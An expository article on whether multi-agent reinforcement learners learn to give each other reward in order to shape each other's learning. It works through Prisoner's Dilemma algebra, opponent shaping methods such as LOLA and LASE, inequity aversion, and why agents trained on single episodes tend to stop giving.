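# Reward-giving between reinforcement learners as a way to shape what others learn

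## Reinforcement learners that share an environment, and the reward they can send each other

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to do more often whatever tends to bring a high numerical score, the reward. In a multi-agent system, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, each from its own reward. Usually that reward comes from the task alone, but some researchers also let agents reward each other, so that one agent's action raises or lowers the reward another learns from. An agent with this ability can change what the other learns to do. This resembles an incentive or a side payment among people, except that the recipient only has to learn from the reward and need not understand the offer.

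It is much less clear whether agents will learn to give each other reward for this purpose. Giving reward away usually leaves an agent with less, and ordinary training discourages whatever lowers an agent's reward.

### How a single agent learns

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment sends back a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and the network's adjustable numbers are its parameters. An episode is one complete run of the task. The return is the reward an agent collects from a given moment until the episode ends, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example,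 a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The return does not include rewards from later episodes.

An update is the change a learner makes to its parameters after one or more episodes. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms, compute it roughly like this:

new θ = θ + β · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and β for the step size. Gₜ is the return from step t onward, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. After an episode, the algorithm makes each action the agent chose more likely in proportion to the return that followed. In practice, programmers subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from Gₜ so that an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than usual.

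An agent learns only about actions it has tried, so it needs to explore. A common method is to choose the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. A policy that outputs probabilities explores without this, as long as none of them is close to zero. Exploration matters when agents reward each other because a recipient that never takes an action can't learn from a reward for it.

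The agent's parameters therefore stay fixed during an episode and change only between episodes. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. The agents played large batches of parallel episodes with their latest policies and learned only after each batch was over. The paper compares this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator collects driving data and periodically sends out a new policy. A policy with memory can still react to events within an episode, for instance by copying a partner's last move, but it cannot acquire a new way of reacting until the next update.

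### Several learners in one game

Researchers call any setting with several agents a game. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, and whenever one agent improves its policy, the experience of all the others changes. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, list this non-stationarity among the basic difficulties of the field. The simplest response is to ignore the problem and run a single-agent algorithm for each agent. Foerster and colleagues call an agent trained this way a naive learner, which treats the other agents' policies as fixed when it computes its own update.

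How much harm this does depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no payment could leave both better off. Where all agents share a single reward, none needs to be paid to cooperate. Payments matter mainly in the mixed-motive games between these extremes, especially social dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated.

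Du and colleagues define the two-player case with four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being the lone cooperator (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating, T > R), fear (cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting, P > S), or both.

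The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use, and with player 1's reward written first, it looks like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

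A little algebra makes the table easier to think with. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the two players cooperate. Weighting each cell by its probability gives player 1 an expected reward of

−p₁p₂ − 3p₁(1 − p₂) − 2(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Multiplied out, the terms in p₁p₂ cancel, which leaves

**−2 − p₁ + 2p₂.**

So cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. This holds because greed and fear both equal 1 in this game. In Murphy's version, the prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and three each if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets five years. The dilemma is the same, but cooperating adds one year to a player's own sentence if the other cooperates and two if the other defects.

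In this formula, player 1's reward falls by 1 for each unit increase in p₁, so a naive learner in that role lowers p₁ with each update. The same goes for player 2 and p₂. Suppose both players start at one half, where each has an expected reward of −1.5. Let each policy have one parameter θ, with the probability of cooperating equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ), and let both players take one exact gradient step of size 1. Both probabilities drop to about 0.438. Each player gains 0.062 from its own change and loses 0.124 from its partner's, so both expected rewards fall to about −1.562. Each player's step would have raised its own expected reward if its partner had not changed, but as both keep updating, their expected rewards move toward −2.

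When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the previous round, either can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Two players who do this get −1 per round, and in the infinitely repeated game tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium. Naive learners mostly fail to find it. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, they ended with an average of −1.98 per round, almost the full penalty for mutual defection. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) still start from the premise that such learners often settle into mutual defection.

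### Letting the players change the payoffs

All of this takes the table of payoffs as given. So did nearly all of multi-agent reinforcement learning until Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the field had inherited an assumption from single-agent reinforcement learning, that the reward function belongs to the environment and agents can only adapt to it. The assumption is natural with one agent, but with several it rules out gifts, trades and bargains. Lupu and Precup dropped it and introduced peer rewards, which come from other agents in the same environment. Their simplest version was the gift, a reward that one agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. They added giving to each agent's possible actions, and agents learned when to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning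 to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) rejected the same assumption, but used a separate learned function to set the rewards that agents give.

Reward-giving looked promising because it can reverse what a naive learner learns in the Prisoner's Dilemma, read as a game where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose player 2 gives player 1 an amount x of its own reward each time player 1 cooperates, with no reward added from outside the game. Player 1's expected reward becomes −2 − (1 − x)p₁ + 2p₂. When x exceeds 1, the slope in p₁ is positive, so the naive algorithm that had moved player 1 toward defection now moves it toward cooperation. Player 2 gains 2 from each act of cooperation and gives up x, so any x between 1 and 2 leaves both players better off than if player 1 had defected. At x = 1.5, they split the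 gain evenly.

### Influencing a learner through ordinary moves

An agent can also influence what another one learns without sending it any reward. This is called opponent shaping, although the "opponent" is often a potential partner, and it was introduced with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method by Foerster and colleagues. A naive learner tries to do well against its partner's current policy, while a LOLA learner tries to do well against the policy its partner will have after one more naive update. It does this by differentiating through that update, which shows how a small change in its own policy would alter the partner's next step and how that altered step would affect its own return. It can influence its partner only through ordinary game actions. In the single-round game above, these actions can't change what player 2 learns, because player 2's slope is −1 whatever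 player 1 does. In the repeated game, player 1 can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which changes what player 2's cooperation earns and so what player 2 learns. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs, and most of them learned something like tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner was paired with a naive one, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners.

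Later work has qualified that success. LOLA assumes a naive partner, and Willi and colleagues pointed out in *COLA* (2022) that this assumption is false when the partner is also a LOLA learner. Meulemans and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that LOLA leads to cooperation when it looks a few updates ahead. When it looks many updates ahead, cooperation breaks down because each agent tries to extort the other by making it cooperate on unfair terms. The original method also needs the partner's parameters, or a model of them fitted to its behaviour. Some later shaping methods, including SHAPER and COALA-PG, need neither and act from their own history of play, but their way of learning is encoded in a network that researchers retrain for each game. Lee and colleagues instead used training to discover an update rule that stays separate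 from the policy it adjusts. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and it had the best average score in their tournament against established shaping methods.

### When a payment takes effect

Giving a partner reward directly changes the quantity it learns from, whereas LOLA influences the partner's learning indirectly. But the giver loses reward before the partner's behaviour changes. Suppose player 2 gives player 1 a reward of 1.5 for cooperating. Player 2's return falls immediately, while player 1 follows the policy it started with until the episode ends. Player 1's learning algorithm then uses the 1.5 to raise p₁, probably by very little. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode, while a given reward affects the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, which generally span several episodes.

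Some recipients can respond sooner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, which are networks that read the whole history of play, on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each model played half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. The models learned to work out whom they were facing and adapt within the episode, with no change to their parameters, and pairs of them came to cooperate. Models trained only against each other ended up defecting. A recipient like this might react to a payment while the giver's episode is still running, provided earlier training had taught it to.

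A recipient without that ability changes its behavior only at its next update. Any extra cooperation that results from player 2's reward therefore comes in later episodes, and player 2's algorithm credits it to the actions player 2 takes in those episodes. In the episode where player 2 gives the reward, player 2 receives only the loss from giving it.

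## When giving reward counts as deliberately shaping another agent's learning

Player 2 might go on paying all the same. It may not have explored enough to learn that payments cost more than they bring in, or a programmer may have written the payments into its code. Player 1 would learn to cooperate either way. So the fact that a payment changed what another agent learned leaves open whether the giver paid in order to change it. Three claims are easy to run together here:

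- The payment changes what the recipient learns.
- The giver benefits from that change.
- The giver pays because of that benefit.

Only a giver that pays because of the benefit is shaping deliberately.

### What "because" means for a learner

These agents need not have any thoughts about their partners, so "because" needs a meaning that an experimenter can check. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an agent's intended outcomes as those that give it its reasons for choosing its policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a similar test. Roughly, something is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat goes on switching as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its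 design process passes. A trained policy is fixed, like the thermostat, but its training would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

A giver counts as deliberately shaping another agent's learning if it would have learned to give less reward, or to reward different things, had its rewards not affected the recipient's updates. This difference must come from the return the giver gets from the recipient's changed behaviour.

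Under the definition, the reason lies in the agent's training, which can end before the influence happens. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), researchers froze a trained agent and used it as a teacher, and independent learners that would otherwise have failed to cooperate learned to do so. The teacher no longer adapted to its pupils, and it influenced them through ordinary game moves, not payments.

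The benefit of shaping a recipient's learning can affect a giver's training if the giver calculates the recipient's next update, as LOLA does, or if the giver's return covers several of the recipient's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used the longer return. A naive language-model agent updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after a series of games, by which time its opponent had updated several times. An agent trained on single episodes neither calculates the recipient's next update nor has a return that spans several updates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive can be present but not revealed if the learning algorithm is short-sighted.

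### Why the payment must depend on what the recipient does

In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, a payment can shape a policy-gradient learner only if its size depends on the recipient's action. Suppose the recipient chooses action a with probability π(a) and earns an average of r(a) for it, and the giver adds c whatever the recipient does. The recipient's expected policy gradient is

Σₐ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · [r(a) + c] = Σₐ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · r(a) + c · Σₐ ∇π(a).

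The last term uses the identity π(a) · ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a). The probabilities add to 1, so their gradients add to 0, and the payment drops out. It also drops out if c depends on a coin toss or the giver's move, because the players move simultaneously and the average payment is therefore the same for every action the recipient can take.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose player 2 gives player 1 a reward of 1.5 whatever player 1 does. Player 1's expected reward rises from −2 − p₁ + 2p₂ to −0.5 − p₁ + 2p₂, but the slope in p₁ is still −1, so player 1 learns to defect exactly as before. If player 2 instead gives x after cooperation and y after defection, the slope is −1 + (x − y), so player 1 learns to cooperate only if x − y exceeds 1. Giving 3 for cooperation and 2 for defection has the same effect on the expected gradient as giving 1 and 0, but player 2 gives up 2 more each time.

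A payment can be contingent on the recipient's action even if the payment rule doesn't refer to that action. Suppose player 2 hands over a fixed share w of its own reward (in this game, of its losses). Player 2's reward rises by 2 when player 1 cooperates, so player 1's slope becomes −1 + 2w. Cooperation is then worth learning for player 1 if w is above one half.

### Where the cancellation fails

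The proof covers a single round and an exact gradient. With repeated rounds, player 2 can make its payment in round 2 depend on what player 1 did in round 1. The payment is then the same for every action in round 2, but player 1's learning algorithm counts it toward the return from round 1, so it is a delayed contingent payment. A recipient with memory can also treat a gift as a signal and act differently after receiving one. If the recipient can affect how long the episode lasts, a flat payment per step also gives it a different total depending on what it does. In a game that an agent leaves once it has caught its prey, this payment rewards it for not catching any.

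Value learners are another exception. They estimate what each action is worth and usually take the action with the highest estimate. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) points out that adding the same constant to all the estimates leaves the usual ways of choosing unchanged. But a learner revises only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so a constant reward doesn't raise them all at once. Suppose player 2 always defects and player 1's estimates have settled at −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Player 2 then starts giving player 1 an extra 3 every round, whatever player 1 does. If player 1 happens to try cooperating, it gets 0 in total. With a learning rate of one half, its estimate for cooperating rises to −1.5, which is higher than the out-of-date −2 for defecting. Player 1 will now prefer to cooperate until it has tried defecting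 once or twice more.

That happened by luck. More often, the payment would arrive while player 1 was defecting and strengthen its existing preference for defection. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that raising all rewards by a constant is equivalent to starting the learner with lower estimates, which makes untried actions look bad. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) relies on the same result, that upward shifts favour what the learner already does and downward shifts favour exploration.

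Something similar happens to policy-gradient learners, because in practice they estimate the gradient from samples. Suppose player 1 starts at p₁ = ½, faces a defector, and learns from one round at a time with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If it cooperates, it gets −3 and its parameter falls by 1.5. If it defects, it gets −2 and its parameter rises by 1. Either way, it becomes less likely to repeat what it just did. With an unconditional gift of 5, cooperating gives 2 and raises the parameter by 1, while defecting gives 3 and lowers it by 1.5, so player 1 becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The average change is −0.25 with or without the gift, as the proof requires, but individual runs can look very different.

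*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour. In one experiment, a learner chose between options worth 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, which amounts to a flat gift of 1 on either option. The learner got stuck on the worse option in 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs, depending on the step size. The experiment used the natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps after improbable actions, and the paper proved a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that subtracting the learner's own expected reward can guarantee convergence to the best policy even with natural gradients. A recipient that does this will soon subtract the flat gift too. So unconditional gifts can affect learning, but mostly by entrenching whatever the recipient was already doing. A giver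 could steer this only by timing its gifts, which would make them contingent.

### Tests an experimenter could run

The most direct test is to freeze the recipient by stopping its updates, train the giver again from the start, and check whether the giver still learns to give reward. The retraining is essential because a giver that has finished learning will keep giving reward whatever happens to the recipient. The frozen recipient should also cooperate some of the time, or a giver that rewards only cooperation will have nothing to reward. A cleaner variant lets the recipient keep learning but removes the transferred reward from what it learns from, while still subtracting that reward from the giver's total. The recipient then changes over time as usual, but it doesn't learn from the transferred reward.

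Changing the recipient's learning rate is a less drastic version of the same idea. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at p₁ = ½, a payment of x for cooperation adds about βx/16 to player 1's probability of cooperating after one exact update with step size β. Halving β halves this effect. A giver that pays to produce this effect should therefore be sensitive to β, and should stop paying when β is low enough. The comparison should use the payment per cooperative act, because total payments also change if the recipient cooperates more or less often.

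The other checks are easier to run but provide less evidence about the giver's reasons. Gifts should reduce the giver's own reward, because otherwise nothing in training discourages them and they can persist for no reason. The natural choice is a zero-sum gift, which reduces the giver's reward by exactly the total the recipients gain. The experimenter can also compare the average gift after cooperation with the average after defection. Finding no difference would rule out shaping in the one-shot game, but a large difference wouldn't prove it, because a fixed rule that doesn't depend on learning can also produce one.

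Finally, the experimenter can stop the payments. If the recipient stops cooperating within the same episode, it was reacting to the payments as they came. If cooperation fades over several updates, the recipient had learned to cooperate and is now unlearning it. A naive learner in the one-shot game should fade this way, because the slope goes back to −1, so fading doesn't count against shaping.

If an agent can give reward but never does, it is hard to tell why. It may have no incentive to, or it may have had too little capacity, too little training or bad luck. *Hidden Incentives* addresses this problem by using extremely simple environments, where a learner reliably pursues any incentive that its algorithm reveals to it. Such environments also seem like the right place to start when studying reward-giving.

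### Gifts repaid in the same episode

Suppose player 2 gives player 1 some reward in round 1, and player 1, whose policy already includes returning favours, cooperates in round 2. Player 2 gains more than it gave, and ordinary reinforcement learning can discover this because the gift and the gain fall in the same episode. But player 1's parameters have not changed, so this is exchange rather than shaping. Player 2 would still give if it were retrained with player 1's parameters frozen.

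The distinction between shaping and exchange is harder to justify for the sequence models of Weis and colleagues, which adapt to a partner within an episode without updating their parameters. Under the definition used here, influencing such a model counts as exchange. One could reasonably call it shaping instead, since adaptation within an episode has much the same effect as an update.

### Agents built to dislike inequality

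Researchers can also make an agent generous by changing what it is rewarded for. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a model from behavioural economics in which a player's utility is its own reward minus two penalties:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here N is the number of players, α is the weight of the penalty for having less than others, and β (no longer a step size) is the weight of the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. With two players, giving away one unit lowers the richer player's reward by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises the richer player's utility if β is above one half. In games with many steps a much smaller β can be enough, because Hughes and colleagues compare running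 totals that decay gradually, and a gap is penalised again at every step until it has faded.

They tested this with two agents in separate rooms. All the apples started in one room, and the agent there could press a button to send any uneaten apples to the other agent. Ordinary learners did not press it. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often, although this could only lower their reward from the environment. The other agent could not repay them, before or after any update, so the giver had nothing to gain from changing what the other agent learned.

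Envy is a harder case. In the Harvest game, five agents gather apples that grow back only if enough are left nearby, and each agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another 50. A fine is a negative reward. A single envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, so its fines changed what the others learned, and it apparently shared in the benefit. But its immediate utility explains the fines. At α = 5, the best value Hughes and colleagues found, each apple of another player's lead lowers an envious agent's utility by 1.25, so wiping out a lead of several apples immediately makes up for the reward it gives up to impose the fine. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not arise. If what the others would later learn had driven the fines, the delay should have mattered much less.

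So these agents do not shape deliberately, even if their designers do. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) raises the related objection that the approach requires someone who can modify an agent's reward from outside and force it to care about others, whereas gifting only adds an action that agents can ignore. The agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) come closer to deliberate shaping, because they get an extra built-in reward for influencing other agents' value estimates in a reciprocal direction. They act to influence learning, but they do so because their designers reward the influence itself, not because of what it later earns them.

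### LASE: gifts set by a formula

LASE, introduced by Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, gives away part of its own reward, so its gifts are zero-sum. It estimates how much environment reward it can expect given what everyone has just done, and compares this with what it would have expected on average had one co-player, j, acted as predicted. The share that goes to j is

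w = (Q_actual − Q_predicted) / ((N − 1) · (Q_best − Q_worst)),

where Q_best and Q_worst are the estimates for the most and least helpful things j could have done. LASE sets negative shares to zero. To predict j's actions, one network guesses what j can see and another guesses what j will do.

This amounts to a reward for being more helpful than expected. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, LASE gives a defector nothing and a cooperator the share 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of cooperation, so the gift shrinks as cooperation becomes normal. Kong and colleagues use payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. If both players start equally likely to cooperate and predict each other correctly, the update rule in the paper's analysis pushes each toward cooperation in proportion to 1 − 1.2p, and p settles at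 5/6. Above that, the gifts are too small to increase cooperation further. In the repeated game, trained LASE agents cooperated somewhat more, with a probability of about 0.93, while ordinary learners defected.

LASE also did well in larger games. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, one of four LASE agents did all the cleaning, earned nothing from the environment and received most of the gifts. With eight agents on a larger map, LASE groups earned a total reward of 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for ordinary learners. Four ordinary learners earned almost nothing, but when Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent among three ordinary learners, one of the three took up cleaning, so the LASE agent could collect apples.

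LASE's gifts changed what a naive agent learned, and LASE benefited. Kong and colleagues describe gifting as a more direct form of opponent shaping, which is a fair description of its effect. But the gift formula doesn't include the recipient's update, and the networks behind it learn only from environment reward, so the later benefit of a gift is never credited to the gift. Another of their experiments comes close to the freezing test. They placed LASE with three scripted agents, one that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. None of them could learn, so a giver that gave only to change its partners' learning would have given them nothing. LASE still gave the most to the cleaner. It must have been predicting the cleaner imperfectly, since the formula gives nothing for help that is fully expected.

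### Hidden gifts

An agent can also help another learn without altering its reward. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a small grid with a door for each and a single key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors are opened. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The gift is hidden because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already held it.

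Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms on this task, including several designed for cooperation, and all of them ended up earning the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. Showing the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Showing them their own last action helped only plain policy-gradient agents, whose success varied widely. An extra reward for dropping the key after use sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to it led agents to avoid the key altogether.

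The researchers then added a correction to the policy gradient, inspired by LOLA. The version that worked best uses only the agent's own policy, but it assumes that the joint reward can be separated from the individual one. The correction made success more reliable. LOLA itself reached a similar median success rate by the end of training but was much less stable.

Dropping the key is not reward-giving, since the recipient still earns its reward from the environment. It does affect learning, because an agent that never gets the key can never learn to open its door. But once the partner knows what to do, the giver benefits in the same episode, so it would have reason to drop the key even for a partner that had stopped learning. This is an easier problem than deliberate shaping because the giver gives up no reward and benefits before the episode ends, but most of the algorithms still failed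 to learn it.

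## Why an agent trained on single episodes has reason to stop giving

The delay between paying and benefiting suggests that an ordinary learner will stop giving. The argument has three premises:

- Giving reward lowers the giver's own reward in the same episode.
- The giver benefits only once the recipient has updated, which means in later episodes.
- Training improves the giver's return within a single episode.

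If all of these premises are true, each update reflects what the giver loses by giving and none of what it gains, so it learns to give less. But each premise fails in some settings, where the conclusion has to be checked separately.

### In a single round, a gift is always a loss

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* proves the simplest version of the claim, for one-shot games with any number of players. Each of N players chooses an ordinary action and, at the same time, a gift gᵢ of zero or more, which the other players share equally. Player i's payoff is

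μᵢ(s) − gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) · Σ gⱼ,

where μᵢ(s) is what the original game pays for the joint actions s, and the sum runs over the other players' gifts. If player i sets its own gift to zero, the other two terms stay the same and its payoff rises by exactly gᵢ. This is true whatever the others do, so every positive gift is strictly dominated: the same action without the gift always pays more.

So all gifts are zero in any pure Nash equilibrium, where each player picks one option with certainty. The paper also proves that adding gifts doesn't change the original game's pure equilibria. At one of those equilibria, a player can't gain by changing its action, and changing its gift as well doesn't improve the result. Gifts also add no new pure equilibria, because any change of action that would benefit a player in the original game would also benefit it in the game with gifts. Gifts are zero in mixed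 equilibria too, where players randomise, because a strictly dominated choice is never part of one. Mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium of the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

This result concerns where learning can end up, and gifts may still matter on the way there. In one of the paper's training runs, for example, agents gave often at first and stopped later. The lemma also assumes that the giver decides on its gift without knowing what the recipient does. A gift made only in return for cooperation is slightly different, because the giver loses reward only when the recipient cooperates.

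### The slope on giving in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose player 2 pays player 1 an amount g for cooperating. With the payoffs used so far, player 2's expected reward is

−2 − p₂ + (2 − g)p₁.

Within an episode p₁ is fixed, so the slope in g is −p₁. If player 1 cooperates half the time, the slope is −0.5, and player 2 learns to lower g.

Suppose player 1 adjusts its probability of cooperating, p₁, directly, as Yang and colleagues assume in their analysis of this game. With a step size of 0.01, each update changes p₁ by 0.01 · (g − 1). Player 2 adjusts g with the same step size, and they start from p₁ = 0.5 and g = 1.5. p₁ rises for about 79 episodes, to 0.71. By then g has fallen to 1, and once it drops below that, it no longer makes up for the reward player 1 loses by cooperating, so p₁ starts to fall. After about 236 episodes player 1 has stopped cooperating. Player 2 still offers a little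 under 0.3, because it gives up reward only when player 1 cooperates and so no longer gains anything by lowering the offer.

Over those episodes, player 2 gains about 134 from player 1's cooperation after subtracting the reward it gives away. Had it never given any, p₁ would have dropped to zero within 50 updates and player 2 would have gained only 25.5. Player 2 learned to stop giving even though giving left it better off overall.

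### How many episodes the giver would have to count

Now suppose that player 2's return covered K episodes instead of one, and that it kept g constant throughout. The easiest place to start is g = 1, where player 1 is indifferent and p₁ stays at 0.5. If player 2 raises g by a small amount ε, it pays an extra 0.5ε per episode for cooperation it would have got anyway. In return, each update adds 0.01ε to p₁. By episode k there have been k − 1 updates, and each unit of p₁ is worth 2 − 1 to player 2, since it gains 2 and pays 1. Adding up all K episodes and dividing by ε, the increase is worthwhile if

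(2 − 1) · 0.01 · K(K − 1)/2 > 0.5 · K,

which means K > 101. Over 10 episodes, the gain is 0.45 and the cost is 5. The cost grows in proportion to K while the gain grows roughly with its square, so a long enough horizon always makes the increase pay, but one episode is nowhere near enough. At K = 1 there is no gain at all.

The figure of about 100 episodes depends heavily on how the recipient learns. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold falls to 11. If player 1 instead adjusts the parameter θ from the earlier example, each update moves p₁ by only a sixteenth as much and the threshold rises to about 1,600. The threshold also depends on the starting value of g. At g = 0, player 1 is drifting toward defection, so player 2 has fewer acts of cooperation to reward, and each extra one brings player 2 the full 2. A small increase in g from 0 therefore gives player 2 a net gain after about 34 episodes.

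Discounting can rule out giving even if the return has no fixed end. At g = 1 and a step size of 0.01, reward one episode later has to count for at least 50/51 (about 98%) of reward now. A discount factor of 0.99 per step would be high enough if each episode were a single round. Over a 50-step episode, it compounds to about 0.6, far too low if the recipient learns at the same speed per episode.

A longer horizon is still not easy to learn from. When Yang and colleagues trained one giver on the results of many recipient episodes at a time, it learned to give rewards, but slowly.

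### When the recipient repays within the episode

The premise most likely to fail in practice is that giving benefits the giver only in later episodes. In a repeated game, the recipient may return a favour a few moves later, within the same episode.

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) tested this with a three-player game in which each player starts with five chips. On its turn, a player must either give one of its own chips to another player or throw one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners split a payoff of 1. Two players that exchange chips can therefore get one half each and leave the third with nothing, whereas all three get a third each if they throw everything away. But a player that has received a chip does better by not returning it.

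Three independent learners soon stopped giving and ended in a three-way draw. When a bot that copied the first learner's actions replaced one of the others, the first learner learned to give, because the bot returned each chip, and it reached the two-way draw.

These gifts were chips, not reward, but their timing is what matters here. The bot never learned, so the learner can't have given chips to change what the bot learned. An agent can therefore learn to give through ordinary reinforcement learning when its partner already reciprocates. The three learners did not develop reciprocity by themselves, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can adapt to an institution that supports cooperation but cannot create one from nothing.

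The result about equilibria also fails when the game is repeated. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* notes that a repeated game can have new equilibria in which one agent's actions depend on receiving a gift. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose player 2 always defects but gives player 1 a reward of 1.5 every round, and player 1 always cooperates. Both get −1.5 per round, compared with −2 for mutual defection. If either breaks the arrangement, both defect from then on and the gifts stop. Player 1 would gain 1 by defecting once, and player 2 would gain 1.5 by withholding one gift, but each would then lose 0.5 in every later round. Neither has reason to break the arrangement if the chance of another round is always at least three in four.

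If both players know which round is last, they should stop giving in that round, since a gift made then can't be repaid, and then in each earlier round by the same logic. Learners don't always end up behaving this way. Weis and colleagues judged their 100 rounds long enough for small networks to behave roughly as if the game had no end.

Their experiments pose a more serious problem for the argument, because their models adapt to a partner within the episode. In one experiment, the researchers froze a model trained only against fixed strategies and trained a second model against it, counting only the reward from single episodes. The second model learned to extort the first. When two such extortionists trained against each other, both became more cooperative. In the mixed training described earlier, the models cooperated only because they had to work out whom they were facing. When the researchers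 supplied that information at the start of each episode, the models ended up defecting.

The extortionist learned to influence how its partner adapted through ordinary moves, even though its training looked no further than the end of the episode. In principle, a giver could learn to reward a recipient that adapts within the episode for the same reason. Weis and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI agents, also learn from context. The argument therefore applies to recipients that change only when their parameters change and don't tend to return favours, but it doesn't show that naive givers will stop rewarding language models.

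### Gifts that cost nothing

A designer can also let agents give reward without losing any of their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2's expected reward is then −2 − p₂ + 2p₁ however much it gives, so the slope in g is zero. Player 2 has no reason to stop giving, but it also has no reason to start, or to reward cooperation more than defection. Whether it gives depends on its initial parameters and on chance.

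*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of gift. The agents were Q-learners, a type of value learner, with a simulated quantum circuit in place of the usual neural network. Pairs played 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds, with 15 runs of each setting. In one version, each gift of 1 reduced the giver's own reward by 1. In the other, each agent could give away up to 10 per episode without losing any of its own reward.

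In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents whose gifts reduced their own reward quickly stopped giving and settled into mutual defection. With free gifts they gave more often, but the frequency fluctuated, and cooperation appeared only in short phases. Kölle and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations may come from periods in which agents learned to associate gifts with behaviour. That is possible, but giving should also drift when it makes no difference to the giver's reward. The agents could observe each other's moves but not each other's gifts, which made it harder to reciprocate a gift within the episode. In Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives the highest reward but hunting alone is risky, free gifts had partial success, though agents eventually gave less there too.

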